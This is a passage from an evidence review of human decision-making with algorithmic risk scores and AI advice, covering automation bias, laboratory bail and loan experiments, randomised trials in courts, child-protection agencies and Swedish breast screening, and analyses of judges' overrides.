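| Person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Person always adopts the AI's answer | 210 | 0 | 210 |

This result matches the pattern in the meta-analysis, where people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. People had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. To match the AI while rejecting 80% of its bad advice, they would have had to accept about half of its good advice.

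### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means discounting a model's advice, typically after seeing it err, even though it is more accurate than the alternative. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to experiments in which people turned away from an algorithm's forecasts after watching it make mistakes, although it still outperformed them. People also forgive another person's errors more readily than a machine's. This aversion is harmful because every useful model errs. Someone using a model that is right eight times in ten will probably see it fail within a few cases. If she then returns to her own judgement, which is right six times in ten, she will make twice as many errors.

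Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, from errors of commission, where they follow it without considering contrary information. Time pressure and knowing that the machine is usually better make both more likely. People may also feel less responsible for a decision when the machine seems to be in charge.

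*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reviews earlier research in which wrong advice misled doctors too. Experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Correct advice made physicians reading heart tracings more accurate than they were unaided, but wrong advice made them far less accurate.

The two tendencies call for opposite corrections, so a manager who warns staff not to trust the score too much may lead them to trust it too little. Being answerable to other people reduces automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. They think this matters for judges, whose decisions are public and who in some places must win elections.

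### Predicting who will miss court

Green and Chen's 2019 experiment gave people a task similar to a bail judge's. They recruited 554 members of the public online and asked each to estimate how likely each of 25 real defendants was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants read a short profile with the defendant's age, alleged offence, criminal record, race and gender. Some also saw the prediction of a model with an AUC of 0.67, about as good as the tools that American courts use.

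| | Brier score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.244 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the score | 0.214 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.193 | 10.1% |

Only 24% of the people who saw the score outperformed it. Participants who expressed more confidence in their predictions did slightly worse. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

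Participants also used the score differently for black and white defendants. Green and Chen measured the score's influence as how far it moved people from their unaided estimate towards the model's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If people without the score say 30% on average, the model's prediction is 40% and people with the score say 36%, the influence is 0.6. The influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants when the model's prediction was higher than people's own, but it hardly differed by race when the model's prediction was lower. Participants' predictions were also higher than the model's 30% of the time for black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants.

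Much of this seems to have been double counting. Black defendants in the data had more previous arrests and convictions on average, and participants added risk for these facts although the model had already included them. Once the researchers accounted for such facts, race had no significant link with departures from the score, though it was still linked to the score's influence when the score was higher. The effect on a typical defendant was small. When the score raised estimates, the increase was 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and the gap could have been due to chance on the researchers' more cautious test.

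### A score can change the threshold too

Participants in the earlier experiment made predictions, but a judge has to decide whom to detain. Supporters of risk tools usually assume that a score improves her estimate of risk and leaves her free to weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this assumption with 2,140 members of the public, who acted as either bail judges or officials awarding home-improvement loans.

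They separated people's estimates of risk from their decisions by measuring how likely people were to detain a defendant, or refuse a loan, at a given level of perceived risk. If a score affected only estimates, two people who both thought a defendant had a 40% risk would be equally likely to detain him, even if only one of them had seen the score.

The score changed how people acted on the risk they perceived. Participants playing judges responded more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. Those awarding loans became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid. Participants' predictions improved, but they also applied a different policy, which nobody had chosen. This complicates the division of labour in which the machine supplies a probability and the person supplies the values. An agency that wants its staff to apply a particular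 threshold may have to state it, because seeing a score can change the threshold they use.

### Prison releases in Catalonia

Most of these participants had never worked in a court. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, included professionals from the justice department of Catalonia, which uses a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners. Participants judged the risk that each of 11 released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime within two years. They made a prediction, saw the prediction of a statistical version of RisCanvi, and could then revise their own. Some participants saw and gave risks as percentages, while others used a score from 0 to 10 that ranked a prisoner against other prisoners. The table gives the average AUC before and after participants saw the tool's prediction.

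| | Percentage: before | Percentage: after | Rank: before | Rank: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Lay people, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 25 professionals | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 14 further professionals | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The tool's own AUC on these cases was 0.75, so one group of professionals using it did slightly better than the tool alone. This is weak evidence of complementarity, because only three of the 11 prisoners had returned to prison. That leaves 24 pairs to rank, and the group's lead over the tool amounts to about half a pair. The 14 further professionals began below the lay people. Portela and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, but the same caution applies to the better result.

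After seeing the tool's score, professionals with a background in criminology or the prison system revised their prediction in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for lay people and 13% for data scientists. Every group in the table except the data scientists gained more from percentages than from ranks. Allegheny's score from 1 to 20 is a rank, so the county might get more from its model by showing percentages instead, though the samples are too small to be sure.

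### Doctors and a failing machine

In Catalonia the tool was equally good throughout. In a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Neely (2026) gives the main figures in a blog post, *A human in the loop is not a control*.

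In the last stage, the AI's suggestions were always wrong. The physicians overruled them more often than not, but still answered incorrectly in about four cases out of ten. The AI may not have caused all of those errors, because the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

The physicians' failure to report the decline is more worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to notice a fault. Six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. A reviewer who never learns the correct diagnosis notices only that a failing machine disagrees with her more often, and she may blame her own hearing. The trial's researchers recommend monitoring by the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions. Neely suggests planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers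 catch.

The collapse was more abrupt than most real failures, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. A tool's decline from 90% to 85% over a year would be harder to notice but would also do less damage.

### Forming a view first

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In a second study from 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people making bail predictions and 732 predicting loan defaults. They measured how much of the performance gap between unaided people and the model each version closed.

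| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown with the case | 46% | 68% |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 60% | 82% |
| Score shown, then the true outcome after each answer | 1% | 33% |

Predicting first worked best in both settings. When the score was higher than people's own estimate, predicting first also cut the racial gap in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the benefit came from training. People's first guesses, made before they saw the score for that case, were better than those of participants who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned from the model's earlier predictions.

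In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, physicians who formed a view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer at once. In the last stage they were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the other group, though with so few physicians the difference may be partly chance. The Catalan experiments suggest a possible drawback to forming a view first. In the second round, lay people who knew they would see the tool's prediction made worse first guesses than people who would not (0.58 against 0.65 on the percentage scale), and Portela and colleagues suspect that they put in less effort. The comparison group had only 17 members.

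*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It re-analyses another rearrest experiment and suggests that having people make their own decision first can improve their reliance on an AI, but may not help them recognise when its judgement is better than theirs. If so, the method would be useful when the model is sound but would offer little protection when it is faulty.

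Berger and Analytis's team propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with decisions that people had already made unaided. In all ten datasets, the method beat showing people the AI's answer, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

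In the 340 disagreements per 1,000 cases described earlier, the tie-breaker would agree with the AI in about 149 of the 210 where it was right, and disagree with it in 61 of the 130 where it was wrong. That makes 210 correct answers, compared with 175 when one person sees the advice and decides. The agency would also get 210 by always following the AI, but with a tie-breaker, at least one person has independently reached every decision.

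The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It is also worse at stopping the AI's errors, because people tend to struggle with the same cases that the AI gets wrong. It still performed better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An agency that fears a sudden failure of its model more than everyday mistakes might reasonably prefer the ordinary arrangement.

### Explanations, feedback and confidence

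Designers often add an explanation of which facts raised or lowered a score. Such explanations did not improve predictions in Green and Chen's second study, and they made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. An explanation can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong, and someone who never learns the outcome cannot tell which explanations deserve trust.

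*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten had told any participants whether their answers were right. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Where people received explanations but no feedback, the combination of person and machine did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where they received both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48.

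These comparisons are between different studies. None of the 74 papers had tested feedback directly by giving it to some participants and not others, and the ten that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Green and Chen made the direct comparison in 2019 and found that feedback made people's predictions worse. After seeing their first outcome, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, presumably because a defendant either misses court or does not.

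How the researchers scored the answers may explain part of the conflict. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an honest answer has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an answer of 0% has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. If the task asks only for yes or no, people who believe either figure will say no, and the exaggeration is not penalised. Feedback after single cases can therefore teach someone how common an outcome is and still make her probability estimates worse. An agency that wants calibrated estimates would do better to tell staff, for example, that 14 of the last 50 families they rated at 30% had the outcome.

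The case for displaying the AI's confidence is weaker, because doing so made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. To use such a display well, a person has to compare the AI's confidence with her own, and Green and Chen's participants were poor judges of their own accuracy. The display might still help a manager decide which cases to send to a reviewer.

### What a short task leaves out

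Like the comparisons of lay people with COMPAS, these experiments usually give participants little or no important information that the model lacks. If participants fail to improve on a score, that is good evidence that they combine recorded facts poorly, but hardly any evidence about whether people could improve on it using information the model doesn't have.

The answers in these experiments also have no effect on the people being scored. Green and Chen's participants earned a few dollars, with a bonus for accuracy. A real supervisor may take more care because a child's safety depends on her, or follow the score more closely because she fears blame for departing from it, so it is hard to say how responsibility would change the results. A single session cannot show whether staff lose their own skill after years of relying on a tool.

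Green and Chen argue that experiments on laypeople are still informative, because judges show many of the same biases as other people. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in hypothetical cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Testing a tool this way before it goes into use is also safer than discovering such problems with real defendants. The experiments are more useful for warning of these problems than for estimating how large an effect will be in a courtroom.

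The experiments also skip some steps of real work. Catalan professionals told Portela and colleagues that when filling in RisCanvi they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a lower rating on another, until the final score matched their own view of the prisoner. Their judgement was therefore part of the score before anyone reviewed it. A participant who receives a completed form cannot adjust the ratings in this way.

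A score may also carry much less weight in a real workplace than in a laboratory. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment inside the admissions office of a selective American university, with 19,545 real applications. They had two models of similar accuracy that put most applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, whereas Green and Chen's participants had moved about 60% of the way towards the model's prediction. The officers were trained staff who had essays and recommendation letters to read, while the participants had one short paragraph about each person.

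## Randomised trials in courts, hospitals and public services

Lee and colleagues could test real decisions because a university randomised which score its staff saw. A few courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies have agreed to similar trials, usually by showing staff a score in a randomly chosen set of cases and withholding it in the rest. If both groups are large, they will be alike in almost every other way, so a clear difference in outcomes is probably due to the score. Unlike most laboratory participants, the staff also have private information about each case and are accountable for their decisions.

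### A bail court in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court clerk numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment, the points system whose recommendations had more false positives than judges deciding alone, only if the case number was even. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn statement about the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family and time in the area (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

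The interim results cover 1,891 people, each followed for a year.

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. But the printout did influence the judge's decisions. They matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 76% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% to 52%. Among the others, it fell from 15% to 11%. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the total number of bail orders hardly changed.

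To find out whether those changes made the decisions more accurate, researchers have to count needless bail orders, which no one can observe directly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare how common these orders were in the two groups. Random assignment should give both groups about the same share of reliable people, meaning those who would come to court if released on a promise. A reliable person either gets a signature bond and comes to court, which the records show, or gets a needless bail order. If a smaller share of one group got a signature bond and came to court, a larger share of that group must have received needless bail orders. The argument assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision.

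Without the printout, 487 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and came to court, compared with 484 of 948 with it. That is about six fewer per 1,000 with the printout, which implies six more needless bail orders. About two more per 1,000 got a signature bond and then missed court. Together, these make about eight more errors per 1,000 cases with the printout, but the margin of error is roughly 74 either way. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it does not rule out a reduction of 30 errors per 1,000.

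The printout may also have affected men and women differently. The judge set cash bail for 21% of women without it and 16% with it, while the share for men rose slightly, from 26% to 28%. The tool does not use gender, so the judge may have combined its score with a separate view about women. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and only 400 of the defendants were women. They found little effect on racial differences.

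### Child injuries in Colorado

The most encouraging trial in child protection took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on the trial, which covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and they chose about 30% of them. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20, much like Allegheny's, that predicted a child's removal from home. The screen showed no score for the other families. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

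One member of the team usually looked up the score after somebody read the allegation aloud but before the team decided. Nobody had to use the score, but the teams mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through the state's hospital records, which depend much less on the agency's decisions than its records of removals do. There were 166 later admissions for injury per 1,000 children without the score and 34 fewer with it, a fall of 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2% (p = 0.068). They also combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children the agency removed from home during the trial and those it did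 not.

These results are fragile. The estimated fall in injuries has shrunk across versions of the study, from 32% in a conference abstract (American Economic Association, *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, 2024) to 29% in a later draft and then 21%. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but did not specify in advance how to combine them. All six fell, but none by enough to be statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level. But when staff tried to look up a score and found the system down, the children fared about the same as those with no score, which supports the view that the score itself made the difference.

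The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health. They were not simply following the score, since they investigated about as many families with it as without it and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Their notes suggest a possible explanation: teams with a score seem to have talked more about family structure and about how circumstances had changed in the light of the family's history. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together that history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation, which the model does not use. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases.

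If this is right, the score helped mainly by giving people more time to use their private information, a benefit that no measure of agreement with the score could detect. But this explanation is less certain than the finding about hospital visits, because the county randomised access to the score, not what the teams paid attention to.

The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores, a gap that closed when the score was available. But the trial included only 170 black children, and one of the groups compared had as few as 23. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported strong evidence that the score had narrowed gaps in children's health between several social groups, but they later traced that result to a problem with a statistical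 command. In their current estimates, those gaps still narrow by half or more, but chance could explain all of the narrowing.

### A score that arrived after the discussion

Douglas County, also in Colorado, tried a very similar tool. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman (2025, *Journal of Human Resources*) found that it had little effect. According to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, the main change was that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills report that discussions also became slightly shorter.

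The county told its teams to discuss a referral and reach an initial assessment before looking up the score. Transcripts of the meetings show that the score rarely changed their minds.

The study could detect changes in decisions more easily than changes in children's lives, partly because of how the county assigned the score. The county randomised teams rather than families, so a family that was reported again could get a team with the score one month and a team without it the next. If half the teams had the score, a family reported three times would have a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one team that had it. The comparison group would then include many families whom the score had also affected, which would make any benefit hard to see. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills conclude that the trial was too small to detect effects on later outcomes, so it does not contradict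 their own finding about injuries.

### More foster care in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied a later stage of the process, where supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. Their trial in Northampton County covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Some supervisors' files contained a risk score alongside the usual records.

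Here the staff did act on the score. When supervisors saw it, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Showing supervisors the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

Reports may fall because fewer children are suffering. They could also fall partly because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. In the Colorado trial, the results for reports differed from those for hospital records. New reports fell by only about 5% overall. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, but all three changes could have been due to chance.

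Whether more foster care is an improvement also depends on how much it helps these particular children and how bad it is to separate a family. A score may move decisions in the direction its designers wanted even if no one has settled that question. A model that predicts removals may also cause more of them through its scores. Its next version will then learn from removals that the scores helped cause, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

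### One radiologist or two

The largest of these trials used a score to decide how much human attention each case received. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one that used AI.

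The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans fell at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to call the woman back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist chose to reveal them. Radiologists were instructed to do this at the end of the reading.

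Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Their main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The table combines counts from the two reports, with the number of interval cancers calculated from the published rates.

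| | Standard reading (52,872 women) | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The AI arrangement found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with about the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. Before the trial began, the researchers had decided to count the new arrangement as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the result narrowly met that standard.

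Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Although random assignment had made the two groups alike, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer came to light afterwards, which leaves a gap of 65. Some of those 65 were probably tumours that would have appeared after follow-up ended. Some might never have caused trouble, and some of the gap may be due to chance. Each extra cancer found at screening raises the sensitivity figure, whether or not finding it helped the patient.

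The types of cancer give some reassurance. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which are among the least likely to need treatment.

The AI group differed from the comparison group in several ways, so the trial cannot show how much the sorting, the visible scores and the marks each contributed. The lead researcher, Kristina Lång, explains in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is now running the same AI on the comparison group's scans. They can then check whether radiologists who saw a low score raised fewer false alarms than colleagues who read similar scans without one. The team also plans to study the next screening round, which should help show how many of the extra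 cancers screening would otherwise have found later.

### Two scores for one applicant

The university admissions experiment instead tested whether it matters which of two scores staff see. Deliberately giving some applicants a misleadingly low score would have been unethical, so Lee and colleagues trained their two equally good models on slightly different past data and used the many cases where the models disagreed.

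Admission hardly depended on which score the officers saw, even when the two were far apart. That is reassuring for anyone who worries that people's prospects will depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but it leaves the score's usefulness unclear. The university had introduced the score in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, when many applicants had stopped sending test scores, to help officers decide which files to read early and avoid overlooking strong candidates. It could be useful for that without affecting final decisions much. The experiment had no group of applications without a score, so it can't show whether having one improved admissions. The models predicted what the university would have decided in the past, and no later event, like a missed court date, would prove an admission decision right or wrong.

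### Why the results differ

These trials are few and differ in several ways at once, so any explanation for their different results is partly guesswork. Part of the explanation is probably how much room there was for improvement. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations were less accurate than the judge's unaided decisions, so the judge had little to gain by moving towards them. The trial also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and a less careful judge might have benefited more. In the Colorado county, teams working without a score were about as likely to investigate low-scoring children as high-scoring ones, although high-scoring children later came to more harm. In Sweden, two radiologists working without AI had missed about a quarter of the cancers that were eventually found, so a good detector could add a lot.

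The two Colorado counties used very similar tools, so the timing of the score may explain some of the difference between them. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw the score while they were still deciding what mattered about a case. Douglas County's teams had already agreed on an assessment and had to be persuaded to change it. This seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that people make better use of a score if they form their own view first. But the laboratory participants were working alone and predicting a number, which is easier to adjust than a decision to close a case that five colleagues have just agreed on.

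The MASAI radiologists also looked at the scan before they saw the AI's marks, apparently without harm. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look again, so she can check it within seconds, whereas a score of 16 for a family gives a caseworker nothing specific to check. In both Colorado counties the screen also showed the percentage chance of removal for each score, but the teams seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

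Staff also need to be able to act on a score. The Colorado teams had a roughly fixed number of investigators, so a score could help only by changing which families they visited. In Northampton County, supervisors who saw a high score could direct services to the child. The Swedish programme was unusual because the score itself gave radiologists more time for the riskiest scans, since most scans needed one reading instead of two.

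The choice of outcome matters just as much. If Grimon and Mills had judged their trial by new reports to the agency, they would have found no clear effect. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans in advance, lists the length of the teams' notes, the time spent on each decision and the rate of investigation among its primary outcomes. The rate of investigation did not change, and the length of discussions did not change significantly. The Dane County trial would have looked like a success if judged by agreement with the tool, but accuracy did not measurably improve. MASAI looks like a clear success on workload and cancers found, but its two groups look closer to equal on interval cancers.

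Serious harms are also rare, so trials need many people to detect a change in them. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. Grimon and Mills calculate that their trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in the number of children removed from home. The trial would therefore probably have found no clear effect on removals even if the score had a worthwhile one.

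### With a score, without one, or the score alone

Most of these trials compare people who have a score with people who don't. An agency can use this two-arm comparison to decide whether to buy the score, but not to decide whether it still needs people to review each case. For example, if staff make 200 errors per 1,000 cases on their own and 170 with the score, the score helps them. If the score alone would produce 190 errors, staff review prevents some of its errors, but if it would produce 140, staff review adds errors. A two-arm trial would find the same reduction of 30 errors in both situations. A three-arm trial can distinguish them because it also tests the score alone.

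None of the courts or agencies used the score alone to decide a group of cases. Grimon and Mills say that this was legally and practically impossible in child protection. Colorado law, for example, requires the agency to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the child's score is low. The agency also may not investigate a high-scoring child if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

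Researchers can sometimes estimate how a tool would have performed alone, even when no trial arm tested it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in Dane County, in a study that is about as close as a court has come to a three-arm trial. The Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation for every defendant, including those whose judge never saw it, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the court had always followed it. The tool alone also tended to do worse than the judge with the printout, and its error rate was clearly higher for missed court dates and new violent crimes.

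The effect of letting the score decide alone is harder to estimate in child protection, because an investigation is meant to prevent the outcome. To judge whether an agency should have visited a high-scoring child, researchers need to know how she would have fared both with a visit and without one. Her risk alone is a poor guide to how much a visit would help. During the previous year, the agency in the Colorado trial had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills estimated the results of letting the score decide in two different ways, and both times the teams that had the score appeared to do better than the score alone. They also found that the score alone would probably have led to more unequal scrutiny of Hispanic and low-income children. These estimates depend on assumptions about children whom nobody visited,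 so they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

MASAI shows that a programme can safely replace two radiologists with one for about nine scans in ten, but it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist is needed for the scans with the lowest scores. Karin Dembrower and colleagues in Stockholm came closer to answering this by comparing several ways of reading the same mammograms from more than 55,000 women, without randomising the women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such studies, reports that in the main comparison one radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250. AI alone also performed about as well as two radiologists. Such a comparison is possible in screening because several readers can examine the same scan without affecting the woman, but an agency can't test both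 visiting and not visiting the same family.

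## Records of overrides in systems already in use

Trials can show whether staff do better with a score, but they rarely show which overrides helped. Courts and agencies that have used scores for years hold records of thousands of overrides, but the same entry can have different explanations. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old whom the tool would have detained. She may have misjudged his risk. She may know something the tool leaves out, such as that he has moved in with an aunt who will drive him to court. Or she may accept that he is risky but think jail does more damage to a teenager than to a man of forty. Only misjudging his risk would be a clear reason to limit her discretion, but an outside observer can't distinguish that from the other two explanations.

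### Bail judges who overrule the tool

The best evidence that overrides are often errors comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A points system scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining. They detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, sometimes by setting bail that the defendant could not pay. Altogether, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

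A judge may override a tool simply because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues, like the New York researchers, compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but used a different cutoff would match the tool exactly.

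The records contain no outcomes for people whom the judge jailed but the tool would have released, a gap known as the problem of selective labels. The researchers filled it by extrapolation, which was possible because the court assigned judges more or less at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of defendants below a certain score see 12% of those released miss court or get arrested, and judges who release 90% see 13%. A straight line through these points gives 14% if judges released everyone below that score. The extrapolation was usually short, since many judges released nearly all the defendants with low scores.

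By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they used their discretion, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The figure was still at least 87% when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst outcomes for everyone else. At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people at random, though that estimate is much rougher, with a standard error of 14 points.

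Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested before their case ended. If judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. The difference could be due to chance, but if judges had been jailing the riskiest people, the estimate should have been clearly higher than 15.9%.

These results would be unfair to judges with some other aim, but the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the weaker judges cared more about the worst crimes. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool, and the results were similar when they counted only violent crime. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial equality,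 since judges who beat the tool on accuracy tended to beat it on racial fairness too. Most of the bad overrides in this city therefore look like prediction errors.

### What the better judges noticed

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the tool from all the others. The better group still includes some judges who probably did worse than the tool, but for whom the evidence is less certain.

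The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. The judges' printed report listed some of these, including the defendant's address and any warning from court staff that he might harm somebody. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct, and too little to the warnings, which do predict it. They set cash bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to require counselling or addiction treatment. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. They then jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

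In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had any money.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts the tool used. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so their departures from their usual pattern added real information. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as the New York judges had, which suggests that their departures added noise.

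Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The differences between judges also lasted: a judge who was one point behind the tool in her early cases was, on average, about 0.7 points behind it in her later ones. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for a court to use them to decide whose overrides to trust.

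Most of these judges decided from the printed report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. The study therefore shows how well they used a page of extra facts, but little about what a judge could learn by questioning a defendant or hearing from the defendant's lawyer.

### Advice without new information

Bail judges in Kentucky had access to each defendant's risk level before the state made any recommendation based on it. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not set cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the policy to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score.

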